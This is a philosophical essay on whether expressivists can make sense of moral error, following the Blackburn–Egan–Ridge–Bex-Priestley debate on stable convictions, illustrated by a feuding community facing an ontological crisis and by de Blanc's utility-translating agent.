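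## Blackburn on error as what improvement would overturn

A member of the ancestor community who supports the feud can say "I think we should go on fighting, but I may be wrong", and she seems to make sense. An expressivist has to explain what she means. Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, compares two cases. Someone who thinks that grass is green, but that he may be mistaken, believes that his belief may not represent the grass accurately. On an expressivist account, someone who thinks that stealing is wrong, but that he may be mistaken, believes that his disapproval of stealing may fail to do something, but it is hard to say what. Attitudes don't usually go wrong by misrepresenting things. If I want the cat to be on the mat and it isn't, my desire is unsatisfied, but I needn't have made a mistake.

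In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn answers that people who worry about being wrong are worrying about possible defects behind their opinions, and about whether the opinions would last if they corrected those defects.

### Inspecting one part of the boat from another

Blackburn starts from qualities he admires: information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He knows that other people fall short in these respects and that this leads them to bad opinions. He thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself, so he can suppose that some of his own opinions are due to the same defects. To investigate, he would rely on some of his opinions while examining others.

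The boat comes from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared people revising their beliefs to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea and can never bring it into dry dock. They can replace any plank as long as they have others to stand on. In the same way, people cannot step outside all their values to check them at once, but they can use some of them to check the rest.

The woman who supports the feud might admire people who find out the facts before condemning anyone, and realise that she has never heard the neighbours' account of the killing. She might also value sympathy, and notice that she has never pictured what the raids are like for the neighbours' children. She doesn't yet think the feud is wrong, but by standards she already holds, she has found two defects that may explain her opinion. She knows only what kind of improvement might change her mind, whereas in the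 case of the great-grandfather's letter, the members could say in advance which fact would show that they were wrong.

Lenman, who also favours expressivism, describes similar checks in *Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology* (2015). A judgement should survive calm reflection, comparison with one's other judgements and knowledge of what caused it. Suppose I find it morally disturbing that you often cycle to work, and then learn that a hypnotist has conditioned me to feel disgust at the word "often". I would surely withdraw the judgement. But my concern for children easily survives learning that humans have it because we are mammals who raise a few young with great care. The causes of a judgement count against it only if the person who made it regards them as discreditable.

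Checks like these are easier if people can describe a situation without building their response into the description. Blackburn pictures a moral sensibility as a function that takes beliefs and perceptions about how things are as inputs and gives attitudes as outputs. John McDowell, his main opponent on this point, thinks that a moral judgement can be a single state in which a person both perceives a moral feature and is motivated. Blackburn objects that this encourages complacency. A boarding-school bully could claim to "just see" that teasing a shy newcomer is appropriate, and dismiss his critics as blind to it.

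Ross and Turner (2005), in *Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complacency*, reply that for McDowell, ways of seeing come from upbringing and training, which can also change them. On either theory, the bully's critics would have to educate him. They seem to be right that Blackburn's theory has no special advantage against bullies. Having a description separate from the response is still useful when an ontology changes, because people can then ask whether an old response suits the new description. The members can ask whether a killing calls for a raid when the dead man is no longer around to mind it. They will find this harder if their only word for the killing is "the debt", which both describes it and demands repayment.

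### From an improved set to plain truth

In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Blackburn explored defining moral truth in terms of improvement. A moral claim would be true if the attitude it expresses belonged to the set of attitudes that would result from taking every possible opportunity for improvement. He had reservations about this definition, partly because improvement might lead different people to different sets.

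Another difficulty comes from a test that Blackburn applied to other theories of truth in *Spreading the Word*. Wright's (1985) review draws attention to the book's conditionals linking method to truth: if I form all my beliefs in a proper way and come to accept a particular claim, then that claim is true. Blackburn thought that such conditionals should generally be acceptable but not trivial, because good methods of inquiry can fail. He complained that coherence theories make them tautologies by defining truth as membership of a suitable system of beliefs. His 1984 definition of moral truth comes close to the same fault. It allows that someone who uses good methods may not yet have reached the truth, since there may be more improvements to make. But it makes "whatever survives every improvement is true" correct by definition, so nobody could sensibly wonder whether a fully improved set of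 attitudes might still contain a mistake.

By 2009, Blackburn preferred deflationism about truth, on which Gibbard also relies. On this view, to say "it is true that the feud is wrong" is just to say that the feud is wrong. A claim is mistaken if and only if its negation holds, so anyone who says "the feud is right" is mistaken if and only if the feud is not right. This isn't very informative, but Bex-Priestley points out that it is no less informative than saying that the judgement that grass is green is mistaken if and only if grass is not green.

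Blackburn therefore uses improvement to explain what people are doing when they worry that they have made a mistake, not to define a moral error as an opinion that improvement would overturn. For him, what makes an opinion mistaken is a moral question, and "it would not survive improvement" is usually a poor answer. If asked why supporting the feud is a mistake, a member will probably say that the feud kills people and settles nothing, not that she would change her mind if she were more mature.

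The difference between worrying about error and being in error matters for value translation. Suppose the community adopts T2, which keeps all the old customs for their own sake, and no improvement would lead its members to give up the feud. If an error were just a view that improvement would overturn, they could not be mistaken about the feud. On the deflationist account, a critic can say they are mistaken because the feud is wrong, whatever they would come to think.

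It is less clear what a member would be thinking if she said this about herself. Ridge (2015) observes in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* that Blackburn never says exactly which state of mind "I might be mistaken" expresses. Egan goes further in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, arguing that quasi-realism implies, for each person, that others can be fundamentally wrong but she cannot.

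### The bookmaker's mistakes

Blackburn's fullest defence of his position compares moral judgements with judgements about the probability of a single event. The comparison opens *All Souls Night*, his reply to the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who criticized expressivism in *On What Matters* (2011).

It is fairly clear what makes a general probability claim true. The probability that a child is autistic, for example, can be understood as a frequency. It is less clear what makes it true that a horse called Eclipse has one chance in ten of winning this afternoon's race. Eclipse belongs to many classes of horses, which win at different rates, and the probability depends on which class we choose. If we keep adding details until the class contains only Eclipse in this race, the frequency is 0 or 1. Richard von Mises, who held that probabilities are frequencies, concluded that nobody should speak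 of the probability of a single event.

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey instead asked what people do when they make such judgements. They show how confident they are, which we can think of as a readiness to bet at certain prices. Someone who will stake $1 to get back $2 if Eclipse wins can express this by saying that Eclipse's chances are at least even. The readiness to bet is neither true nor false, but it may be foolish, and a friend who knows that the horse is ill can argue against it. For Blackburn, the judgement about Eclipse's chances puts the readiness to bet into a form that people can discuss, accept or reject. He thinks moral judgements do the same for attitudes.

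He then describes two bookmakers. Bill can offer 100 to 1 against horses like Eclipse and still make a profit, because he watches the gallops, studies form and listens to gossip. Kevin, who is worse at this, can't risk more than 10 to 1 and gets fewer customers. A bookmaker breaks even at 100 to 1 if the horse wins one such race in 101, and at 10 to 1 if it wins one in 11, so Kevin leaves a much wider margin for his ignorance. But even Bill sometimes says "I was wrong". He says it when he should have known better, perhaps because he trusted an unreliable stable boy. An outsider's win isn't enough by itself, since improbable things happen.

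Blackburn thinks there are two answers to what the truth about Eclipse's chances consists in, neither very exciting. One is that it is true that Eclipse's chances are high if and only if Eclipse's chances are high. The other is to give the evidence, such as his fitness, his record and his champion jockey. Having a champion jockey is not part of what "likely to win" means, just as killing people is not part of what "wrong" means, but each can be a good reason for making the judgement.

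Parfit objected that Blackburn's account of error is circular. On that account, an attitude is mistaken if we would give it up when our standpoint improved. But to explain why the new standpoint is an improvement, Blackburn would have to say that attitudes formed from it are less likely to be mistaken, which uses the word he is trying to explain.

Blackburn replies that the same objection would apply to Ramsey's theory, where it clearly fails, because we can explain why Bill is a better bookmaker than Kevin without a theory of what true chances consist in. In ethics, becoming better informed is a fairly uncontroversial improvement, and becoming more sympathetic, imaginative or coherent might also count. Calling a change an improvement is a value judgement, which Blackburn acknowledges by adding, "So say I, and I hope you do as well". *Gibbardian Humility* (2014), also by Lenman, similarly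 counts gains in sensitivity and imagination as improvements "by my own present lights".

Blackburn seems to avoid the charge of circularity, because he does not define error by improvement. But this doesn't show that moral improvement is as easy to recognise as improvement at bookmaking. Bill can check his judgement against his profits because, as Blackburn admits, everyone agrees that the aim in betting is to win, while in ethics people often dispute what is desirable.

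Mistakes in value translation are even harder to detect. Bill learns from hundreds of races, but a community may go through only one ontological crisis in its history. To count its profits afterwards, it would need to know what counts as a profit in the new world, which the translation was supposed to settle. The comparison with betting explains how the members can coherently say they translated badly, but gives them little help in finding out whether they did.

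### Approval before and after a change

If improvement is judged by a person's own standards, it matters when she judges it, because an improvement may change her standards too. Blackburn notes that she can regard a change as an improvement "either antecedently, or post hoc". One of his examples is a gallery visitor whose taste is replaced step by step. Other people may go through a conversion, or become complacent with age.

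All of these people may approve of what has happened to them. The gallery visitor may also have approved of each small step, though he would have been dismayed at the start to see where the steps were leading. The convert may think he was blind before he converted, but at that time he would have thought that conversion blinds people. The complacent man sees nothing in himself to improve, but complacency is a fault, and it makes him a poor judge of whether he has others.

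Ridge distinguishes three times at which a person might judge a series of changes: now, at the end, or at each stage, always by the standards she has at that time. He thinks the judgements at each stage matter most in deciding whether someone could rationally give up a belief, because if no step seems bad to her when she takes it, she could reason her way out of the belief.

Bex-Priestley illustrates this by imagining a hall of possible observers, arranged by how informed and how sensitive they are. He most admires Irene, but she would rather be Jon, so he had better trust Jon, who in turn would rather be Karen. The chain may end with someone like Edna, who is happy as she is, or it may go on forever or loop back on itself. But an observer's being content is not enough reason to trust them. Bex-Priestley notes that many of the contented observers are stuck in their ways, and that most of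 these are not admirable.

Blackburn does not apply the distinction to changes of ontology, but approval afterwards is an especially weak test there. Suppose de Blanc's agent, in the corridor with five locations, had the goal of reaching the right-hand end, and it adopts a bad translation that assigns utility 1 to the fourth location and 0 to the rest. It walks to the fourth location and stays there. If it then considers de Blanc's own translation, it will calculate that this would have taken it to the fifth location, to which it now assigns utility 0, and conclude that it was lucky not to have adopted it. An agent that had adopted de Blanc's translation would think the same about the bad one.

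The result is general. Let V be the utility function an agent has adopted, V′ any alternative, and a(V) and a(V′) the courses of action that each ranks highest. Then

V(a(V)) ≥ V(a(V′)),

because a(V) is by definition the best available course according to V. Judged by V, adopting V always looks at least as good as adopting anything else. The agent would approve of its translation whether the translation was good or bad, so its approval is no evidence that the translation was good.

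Human beings are less single-minded. If the community translates badly and keeps the feud, its members still love their children and may come to hate what the raids do to them. Their approval of T2 is therefore some evidence in its favour, but only weak evidence, because people who have reorganised their lives around a set of values tend to approve of those values. If they come to regret T2 anyway, their regret is stronger evidence against it than their approval would have been for it.

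It also wouldn't help much if the members said that they *knew* the feud was right. Blackburn thinks that to claim knowledge is to judge that there is no serious prospect of an improvement that should undermine one's confidence. This removes the motive for further inquiry, but people can claim knowledge too early, and others can reject their claim. If supporters of T2 and T4 both claimed to know, at most one side would be right, and both claims might be premature.

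Approval before the change has a different weakness. While the members still believe in the ancestors, they may reject T4's recommendation to end the feud because ending it would displease the ancestors, but they lose this reason when they stop believing in them. The members can condemn almost any translation by their old values, since every translation gives up something, and the change has unsettled those values. In the case of w₃, the world with one family life and no separate persons, the members cannot even consider the question in advance, because they cannot yet describe w₃.

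Judging each step as it comes avoids both problems but allows values to drift. A community might move from pleasing the ancestors to honouring their memory, then to protecting the family's good name, then to punishing insults to it, and end up feuding with a clan that had never harmed anyone. Each step could seem a sensible continuation of the last. Someone would have to compare the community's final values with its original ones to notice the drift.

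The members can judge the manner of the change beforehand. They can approve in advance of whatever they conclude after hearing everyone, finding out the facts and sleeping on it, and distrust whatever they conclude in a panic. They need standards for a good discussion that will still make sense when it is over, but they don't need to know where it will end.

### Whether the virtues survive the change

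Blackburn's list of virtues mentions no particular goal, so it looks like a good source of such standards, but its words also belong to somebody's ontology. The table shows what those words might mean to the ancestor community before and after two changes.

| Quality | While the ancestors are around | Once they are gone | In w₃, with no separate persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Knowing the facts, including what the ancestors want | Knowing the facts, without the ancestors' wishes | Knowing the facts under new descriptions |
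| Coherence | Having no conflicting judgements | The same | The same, for judgements that can still be stated |
| Imagination | Seeing things from the position of another person, living or dead | Seeing things from the position of another living person | Unclear, because there are no other persons |
| Sensitivity | Noticing when the living or the dead are hurt or slighted | Noticing when the living are hurt or slighted | Unclear, because it is not obvious whose hurt it is |
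| Maturity | Being ready to take on one's elders' duties, including the feud | In dispute between those who would keep the feud and those who would end it | In dispute, and harder to define |

The virtues remain fairly usable without the ancestors. The members lose one use of imagination and sensitivity, but they keep the others and can still apply both virtues to the neighbours. Only maturity is a serious problem. If a grown man in this community is expected to take up his father's quarrels, a young man who refuses to fight will look childish, and the standard meant to test the feud is already biased towards it. The members can deal with this as Neurath's sailors would, by using imagination and coherence to examine their idea of maturity.

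In w₃, more of the virtues we would use to judge improvement are themselves in question. Information and coherence survive best, but they are the least likely to count against the feud, since people can be consistent and well informed and still want revenge. Sensitivity and imagination seem more likely to count against it, but they need translating themselves. Suppose a member used to picture the grief of a neighbour whose son had died in a raid. One way to translate this habit is to attend to the pain in another part of the same family life, and if the two clans have intermarried, the feud then looks like self-injury. Another is to treat the habit as a relic of the belief in separate persons and drop it, which removes the most effective source of criticism of the feud. Whoever chooses between these translations has largely decided about the feud already, so they can't cite sensitivity as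 an independent reason for that decision.

Blackburn can reply that nobody needs independent reasons of that kind. The members could judge the two translations of sensitivity by whatever else they still care about, such as their children's health or their music, and later use the improved notion of sensitivity to judge those. People would probably proceed this way, and it will work if enough of their outlook stays in place, which is not guaranteed.

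He also says that a person can worry about falling short of standards that he has not yet discovered but would be glad to be taught. A member facing w₃ could have this worry, and could hope to acquire whatever deserves to be called sensitivity in the new world. The hope makes sense and might keep her from settling too soon, but she can't use it to decide which of the two translations to choose.

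## Whether a stable conviction can be mistaken

Suppose the woman who supports the feud has settled into w₃. She has heard everyone, learned the facts and examined her other judgements, and nothing she would count as a further improvement would change her mind. Her support for the feud is now a *stable conviction*. If it is also wrong, she is in *fundamental error*. Can she think that she might be in fundamental error?

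A fundamental error need not concern anything important. James Lenman's example in *Gibbardian Humility* is a dispute over whether it is wrong to open a boiled egg at the big end. An opinion about eggs would be a fundamental error if it were false and its holder would never regard any change that removed it as an improvement. The woman's thought is also an ordinary one. Ridge finds it perfectly natural to say that one has excellent evidence for an opinion, doubts that further investigation will overturn it, and might still be mistaken. People also say things like "I think I'm not morally required to give all my money to UNICEF, and I hope I'm right about that."

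### Egan's argument

In 2007, Egan argued that quasi-realists cannot make sense of such thoughts. His target was Blackburn's account, which explains doubt in terms of improvement. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A conviction of mine is mistaken only if some improving change would lead me to abandon it.
2. If a conviction of mine is stable, no improving change would lead me to abandon it.
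3. So none of my stable convictions can be mistaken.
4. Other people's stable convictions can be mistaken.
5. So there is a kind of moral error that other people can make, but I know that I can't make it, and I know this without examining any of my opinions.
6. Nobody has a guarantee of that kind.

Steps 5 and 6 contradict each other. The usual support for step 4 is Gibbard's perfectly consistent Caligula, who is surely wrong even though no series of changes he would welcome would lead him to stop. Step 6 relies on Blackburn's own remark about smugness.

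The asymmetry arises because an expressivist can condemn Caligula's opinion just by rejecting it, whatever Caligula would regard as an improvement. But I can't reject an opinion while I hold it, so to doubt one of my own I need another standpoint from which it might look wrong. Blackburn offers the standpoint of an improved version of me. If that version would agree with me, I seem to have no standpoint left from which to doubt my opinion.

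Ridge adds that everyone who accepts quasi-realism can reason in the same way. Suppose the woman and her cousin both accept it and have opposite stable convictions about the feud. She concludes that he may be fundamentally mistaken and that she can't be, while he concludes the reverse. If the theory guarantees that each of them is right, both are right about the feud, which is impossible.

### Blackburn's reply

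Blackburn answered in 2009 that Egan had used "improving change" in two senses. Egan officially defines stability by the changes that the believer *would endorse* as improvements, but in the argument he treats a stable conviction as one that would survive any change that *is* an improvement. According to Bex-Priestley, Blackburn separated two principles, which say roughly this:

- **(M)** If nothing I could recognise as an improvement would undermine a conviction of mine, the conviction is true.
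- **(I)** If nothing that is an improvement would undermine a conviction of mine, the conviction is true.

Blackburn accepts (I) and rejects (M), but Egan's argument needs (M). The complacent man's convictions are all stable, so by (M) they are all true. By (I) they may well be false, because learning to listen to his neighbours would be an improvement even though he would never see it as one. A quasi-realist can say that his stable convictions may well be false, and that she might become like him.

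Principle (I) creates no asymmetry between my convictions and my neighbour's, since it is equally acceptable for both. But its content depends on what counts as an improvement. If replacing a false conviction with a true one always counts, (I) is trivial, because no false conviction could survive being corrected. If only gains in qualities like information, sympathy and coherence count, (I) is a substantial claim, open to reasonable doubt, about how well those qualities lead people to the truth. Blackburn earlier held that links between good method and truth should not be trivial, which favours the substantial reading, though that reading is harder to defend.

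Nor does Blackburn accept step 1 as an account of what error is, since he uses improvement only to explain doubt.

### The missing state of mind

Sebastian Köhler replied in 2015 that Blackburn had corrected Egan's argument without meeting the challenge behind it. Blackburn had shown that expressivists don't have to claim they are immune to stable error, but he had not said what state of mind a person is in when she thinks "I might be stably mistaken". Ridge agrees. It would not help Blackburn to complain that his critics beg the question by ignoring the difference between what is an improvement and what I regard as one, because quasi-realists have set out to earn the right to make realist-sounding remarks.

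Someone else's fundamental error is easy to describe. To think that Caligula's conviction is stable but might be mistaken is to

- believe that it would survive every change he would regard as an improvement,
- approve of some other course of improvement, and
- believe that a person who had completed that course might reject his conviction.

The changes I approve of are the same ones I regard as improvements. So to think that my own stable conviction might be mistaken, I would have to believe both that it would survive all those changes and that it might not. Köhler concluded that "the very thought that I might myself be in fundamental error is inconsistent".

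### What would happen and what might

Ridge denies that the two beliefs conflict. I am sure, for example, that my pen would fall if I dropped it. I also admit that I might drop it without its falling, since I haven't entirely ruled out that a fairy will hold it up. The claim about what *would* happen concerns situations close to the actual one, while the claim about what *might* happen concerns every situation I haven't entirely ruled out, however far-fetched.

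A belief is stable if it would survive every improvement in the believer's outlook. Ridge's example is his belief that pleasure is sometimes good as an end. He is confident that if he asked a moral saint whose word he would trust, the saint would not tell him otherwise. But he is not certain, and he may be unable to imagine evidence against the belief only because his imagination is limited. So he can think that the belief is stable and also that it might be mistaken.

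Ridge gets this result from an account of the word "might". On his hybrid version of expressivism, a moral judgement combines an attitude, which rules out certain standards for acting and believing, with an ordinary belief about the standards that remain. To think that an opinion might be false is to believe that some acceptable standard would, on some possible evidence, permit a person not to favour that opinion. Quasi-realists could then give a simple reply, that a standard could permit someone either to keep a conviction or to give it up. Ridge doesn't rely on this reply, because he finds it plausible that the same evidence cannot permit both. He relies instead on including all the evidence that the person has not ruled out, not just the evidence she expects to find.

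Egan could respond by replacing "would" with "could". Ridge calls a conviction *hyper-stable* if no possible series of improvements could overturn it, and he concedes that an expressivist who considers her own conviction hyper-stable can't consistently say it might be mistaken. But he thinks nobody should be so certain. Even the belief that pleasure is sometimes good conflicts with some forms of Stoicism and with nihilism, the view that nothing is good, and clever people have defended nihilism. A person who gives such views no chance is smug whether or not she is an expressivist.

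A remaining question is what would be true if one of my opinions *became* hyper-stable. Ridge answers that I would judge this more dogmatic version of myself by my actual standards and find him too sure of himself. Expressivism does not require me to adopt the standards of every person I might become.

Ridge acknowledges that his solution assumes people can be more or less confident of a moral claim, which expressivists find difficult to explain. He says that he has reduced two problems to one. Michael Smith argued that expressivists can't distinguish three features of a moral judgement: how important it takes something to be, how certain the person is, and how easily new information would change that certainty. A member of the community might think that the rites matter enormously if they matter at all, be only fairly sure that they do, and be unlikely to become more or less sure. If her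 judgement is an attitude with a single strength, it is unclear which of the three that strength represents. Ramsey could use bets to measure confidence that the horse Eclipse will win, because the race settles them. But nobody can say what would settle a bet on whether pleasure is good, and James Dreier has doubted that any betting behaviour corresponds to confidence in a moral claim.

### Whether the asymmetry matters

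Other defenders of quasi-realism accept some asymmetry but deny that it does any harm. In *Gibbardian Humility*, Lenman treats smugness as a vice of people who argue with each other. The opposite vice is a collapse of confidence in one's own convictions, and the virtue between them is cautious confidence. He is unashamedly sure that rape and torture are wrong, though he remembers that history is full of people who were equally sure of things he rejects. He asks for reciprocity, meaning that I should not demand more humility from you in our conversation than I am willing to show. A quasi-realist can accept this rule without any special exemption.

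This answers the charge of smugness well enough for arguments within the community. If the woman asks her cousin to reconsider the feud, she has to reconsider it too, whatever her theory of moral judgement implies about her immunity. But a rule for conversation doesn't help someone who is alone with a stable conviction and wonders whether it is true. Lenman concedes that moral truth, as expressivists understand it, isn't objective enough for isolation from it to be a real possibility. He is more worried that people could become isolated from one another, so that no moral community would be acceptable to all of them.

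He also imagines the Others, clever creatures in a remote galaxy whose moral beliefs are alien and perhaps horrible to us, but he does not want to call them wrong. "Not really, they are just very different", he writes. For him, the point of moral talk is to work out how to live with people we have to live with. On this view, it is uncertain whether the members could call their own descendants mistaken if the move to w₃ eventually made those descendants as strange as the Others.

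Horgan and Timmons, whose Moral Twin Earth argument was aimed at realists, defend quasi-realism on this point. They hold that quasi-realists need not make room for certain thoughts about fallibility, because those thoughts belong to metaethics and not to ordinary morality, and that the resulting attitude to other people is not objectionably smug. But a person who says "I can't imagine what would change my mind, and I hope that isn't because there's something wrong with me" is having a fairly ordinary moral thought, even though nobody outside philosophy uses the word "stable" in Egan's sense. She needs no theory of what moral judgements are to have that thought.

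### A conditional that realists can deny

Bex-Priestley agrees with Ridge that a person can think her conviction would survive improvement while allowing that it might not. He doesn't think this settles the matter, and he complains that Ridge uses "smug" in a new sense. He calls the vice of being certain that nothing could change one's mind *misplaced certainty*. Egan's smugness is the belief that one is guaranteed against an error that others can make. If expressivism is true, misplaced certainty leads to that belief, but a realist with the same vice can avoid it, because she can be certain that nothing would ever change her mind and still think that her opinion may not match the facts.

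Bex-Priestley's own argument doesn't require me to be certain that a conviction is stable, since one of mine may be stable without my knowing it. To think that it might be both stable and false, I would have to approve of a course of changes and believe that the conviction might be both bound to survive those changes and capable of not surviving them. Since this is inconsistent, Bex-Priestley concludes that an expressivist must accept what he calls the Anti-Realist Conditional: "Necessarily, if my judgement J is stable, then it is true."

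Someone who accepts the conditional can still doubt any of her opinions, but only by doubting that they are stable. This can be put in terms of probability. If A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, so her confidence that the conviction is true should be at least as great as her confidence that it is stable:

P(the conviction is true) ≥ P(the conviction is stable).

If the woman is 95 per cent sure that her support for the feud is stable, she must be at least 95 per cent sure that the feud is right. A realist can be 95 per cent sure that nothing would change her mind but much less sure that she is right, for example because she suspects that her upbringing has damaged her judgement beyond repair.

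Because Bex-Priestley accepts that he is immune, he has to give up step 4 or step 6 of Egan's argument. He sees two ways to give up step 4. One is to hope that everyone's improvements would lead to the same opinions, so that even Caligula would eventually find a path he approved of. The other is to say that Caligula's stable judgements are correct in their own way and that we don't really disagree with him. Bex-Priestley can't believe that Caligula speaks the truth about torture, so he gives up step 6. He knows in advance that he can correct his own mistakes in ways he would welcome, but he has to find out whether the same is true of anyone else, including his past and future selves. So far he hasn't met anyone he considers beyond correction.

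He concludes that quasi-realism fails, at least if its aim was to let expressivists make every moral claim that realists can make, because a realist can deny the conditional. He doesn't regret this, since expressivists can still doubt themselves and learn from better judges, and the theory is no longer at risk of becoming indistinguishable from realism. He also counts it as an advantage against sceptics. A realist has to explain why Caligula's moral faculties are faulty and hers are not, whereas an expressivist can't coherently think of herself as a hopeless inquirer.

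That advantage seems smaller than he suggests. Even if I can't coherently think that I am beyond correction, I may still be, and an observer could think so without confusion. Bex-Priestley partly answers this by saying that his access to moral truth would be due to qualities that make him a fairly decent inquirer, not to his being who he is, but Caligula would say the same about his own qualities.

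### Doubt without improvement

Egan, Köhler and Bex-Priestley all reach their conclusions by explaining doubt in terms of changes that the doubter approves of. One objection is that any such explanation turns expressivism into a theory about which things are right and wrong. If "the feud might be wrong" always means that a suitably improved version of me might reject it, I seem committed to the view that the feud is wrong if and only if that version of me would reject it. This is an *ideal observer* theory, one of several rival theories in ethics, and a person should be able to doubt the feud without accepting that theory. Bex-Priestley anticipates part of the objection by saying that the best observers would believe the truth, not that their believing it makes it true. But the commitment to the "if and only if" claim remains, even without a claim about which side explains the other.

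Another approach leaves improvement out. In *Fallibility for Expressivists*, Beddor holds that a person who says "I believe that lying is wrong, but I might be mistaken" expresses moral uncertainty. This removes step 1 of Egan's argument, because being unsure of something is different from expecting to change one's mind about it. Someone who has burned a lottery ticket without reading it can be almost sure that it didn't win and quite sure that nothing will change her mind, yet still think that it might have won. In the same way, the woman could be 90 per cent sure that the feud is right and entirely sure that no improvement would change that figure. She would then have a stable conviction and a 10 per cent doubt about it, which the inequality above does not allow.

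Doubt about the lottery ticket is doubt about what number was on it, but an expressivist can't say that the woman's remaining doubt concerns a moral fact that her attitude may fail to match. Beddor therefore has to explain moral uncertainty in expressivist terms, a problem that Ridge also left open. Nicholas Makins took up the same problem in *Attitudinal Ambivalence* (2022). A successful explanation will probably answer Egan as well. If none succeeds, Bex-Priestley's conditional is hard to avoid, because doubt could then only be about improvement.

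### When the standard of improvement has changed

Writers in this debate mostly write as if a person's idea of improvement stays roughly the same while her opinions change. An ontological crisis can change both. Suppose that before moving to w₃, the woman valued sensitivity and would have turned against the feud if she had pictured the raids as the neighbours' children saw them, so her support for it was unstable. On moving to w₃, she stops valuing sensitivity, which she now regards as a relic of the belief in separate persons. Nothing she now counts as an improvement would make her picture the raids that way, so her support for the feud becomes stable.

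She has learned nothing in favour of the feud. Her conviction became stable because she lost the standard that threatened it. By (M), the conviction would now be true, so a person could make her opinions true by forgetting how to criticise them. This seems a better reason for rejecting (M) than any based on smugness. By (I), the conviction can still be false, because recovering her sensitivity may be an improvement whether or not she would welcome it. But she can't apply (I) to her own case. If she suspected that she ought to have kept her sensitivity, she would count recovering it as a possible improvement, and her conviction would no longer be stable.

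She is in a better position when she judges herself at other times. Ridge's remark about his more dogmatic self applies directly. While she still values sensitivity, she can think "I may come to support the feud in a way that nothing will shake, and I will be wrong." Bex-Priestley can agree, since his guarantee doesn't extend to future selves. "Necessarily" in his conditional must therefore cover only situations where she keeps her present standard. Otherwise the conditional would require her to approve of any standard she might acquire.

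Ridge considers a conviction stable if it would survive every series of changes that its holder would approve of *at the time of each change*. Such a conviction might still not survive a series of changes that its holder approves of now. Suppose the woman now thinks it would be good to hear the neighbours' account of the killing and then visit their children. The visit would end her support for the feud, but hearing the account would make her so angry that she would see the visit as weakness and stay at home. Because she would not approve of the visit when the time came, her conviction is stable in Ridge's sense.

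She can therefore think, without contradiction, that her conviction is both stable and mistaken, provided she trusts her present judgement about the visit more than the judgement she would have in her anger. Bex-Priestley recommends deferring to the people we admire about what would improve them further. On that advice, she would trust the better-informed woman who stays at home. But being better informed about the killing doesn't make that woman a better judge of whether to visit. The table shows which thoughts are open to her.

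| What the woman thinks | Is it consistent for an expressivist? |
|---|---|
| "After the change, I may have a stable conviction that is mistaken." | Yes. She judges her later self by the standard she has now. |
| "Before the change, I had a stable conviction that was mistaken." | Yes, for the same reason. |
| "I would approve of no step that ended this conviction when I came to take it, but the course I approve of now would end it, so it may be mistaken." | Yes, if she distrusts the judgement she would have partway through. |
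| "It would survive every change I approve of now, but it may be mistaken." | Köhler: no. Ridge: yes, unless she is certain that it would survive. Bex-Priestley: yes, but only if her doubt is about whether it would survive. |

She can use the first of these thoughts before the move to w₃. If the members expect the move to disturb their standards, they can write down now what they would want to ask about the feud afterwards, including what the raids do to the neighbours' children. Their later selves may not care about these questions. But if they still care about what they once thought worth asking, they will count reading the document as an improvement, and any conviction that would not survive the reading was not stable.

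De Blanc's agent can judge improvement only by its utility function, so it couldn't use such a document. It approves of whatever translation it has adopted, so every goal it could adopt would be stable, and stability is therefore not evidence that the translation was right.

The agent could doubt its translation only if it kept more than one. Suppose the agent in the corridor with five locations is 80 per cent confident that its old goal meant the right-hand end, which is now location 5, and 20 per cent confident that it meant three steps from the left-hand end, which is location 4. Location 5 then has an expected utility of 0.8 and location 4 has 0.2, so the agent walks to the right-hand end. Both readings of the goal make the same predictions about what the agent will see, so nothing it observes in the corridor will change these figures, and it will have a settled opinion that it permanently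 doubts. If the doubt is about what its designer had in mind, there may be a fact that would settle it, such as what the designer wrote in a note. If the doubt is about which location is worth standing at, an expressivist still has to explain what the agent has 20 per cent confidence in.

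## Whether exactly one translation is correct

The woman who supports the feud and the cousin who opposes it may both hold stable convictions, reached by steps that seemed good at the time. For a realist, at most one of them can be right about T2, which keeps the feud along with the other old practices. An expressivist may want to say the same, but could also say that the question has no determinate answer. *Fallibility without Facts* (Gamester 2022) offers a theory of correct judgement that explains when each of these responses is right.

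Gamester begins by asking what makes a moral judgement correct, a question Blackburn declined to answer. He argues that deflationism doesn't help, because calling it a fact that the feud is wrong doesn't let a member who opposes the feud think that the facts might differ from what she believes. Blackburn holds that the question is just a moral one. Gamester finds this circular, because the puzzle was how a judgement that is fundamentally an attitude could be correct or incorrect at all.

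He therefore tries to say what correctness is without mentioning moral facts. A crude theory of this kind would be that a judgement is correct if and only if I agree with it. That theory makes me infallible, so a better one has to allow that I can be mistaken.

### Improving by one's own lights

Besides norms about what to do, people accept *higher-order norms*, which are norms for accepting other norms. Examples are "hear both sides before judging a quarrel" and Blackburn's preference for informed and sensitive opinions over ignorant and callous ones. Gamester prefers the picture of Neurath's boat, in which people assess each higher-order norm by the others, so a person's standards for changing her mind can change along with the rest of her outlook. A hierarchy of higher-order norms would instead need a top level that no norm governed.

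One outlook is better than another *by the lights of* a third if this follows from the third outlook's higher-order norms and the non-moral facts. In the most important case, a person's own outlook does the judging, and ranks some other outlook above itself. Gamester uses this relation to define *accessibility*:

x is accessible from y if and only if x is better than y by y's lights, or x is accessible from some z that is better than y by y's lights.

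An outlook x is accessible from an outlook y if one can get from y to x by a series of steps, each of which is an improvement according to the outlook one is about to leave. The starting outlook may still rank the final one below itself. An outlook's *improvement set* contains that outlook and every outlook accessible from it. Gamester marks the term with an asterisk as a reminder that the steps only have to seem like improvements to the person taking them.

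An outlook is a *stable point* for a judgement if it accepts the judgement and so does every outlook accessible from it. It is a stable point for *not* accepting the judgement if neither it nor any outlook accessible from it accepts the judgement. Not accepting a judgement is different from accepting its negation, because a person can be undecided. An outlook is an *unstable point* if, however far one improves from it, some further improvement would change one's mind about the judgement. A person's conviction is stable in this sense only if no series of steps she would approve of could change it, which is a stronger condition than that she never will change her mind. Ridge calls such a conviction hyper-stable.

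A set of outlooks *favours* a judgement if every outlook in the set is, or can reach, a stable point for it. The set *disfavours* a judgement if every outlook in it is, or can reach, a stable point for not accepting it. The table applies these definitions to the judgement that the community should adopt T2 and omits unstable points.

| Stable verdicts within reach | What the set favours | What the set disfavours |
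|---|---|---|
| Accepting T2 only | Accepting T2 | Rejecting T2 |
| Rejecting T2 only | Rejecting T2 | Accepting T2 |
| Staying undecided only | Nothing | Both |
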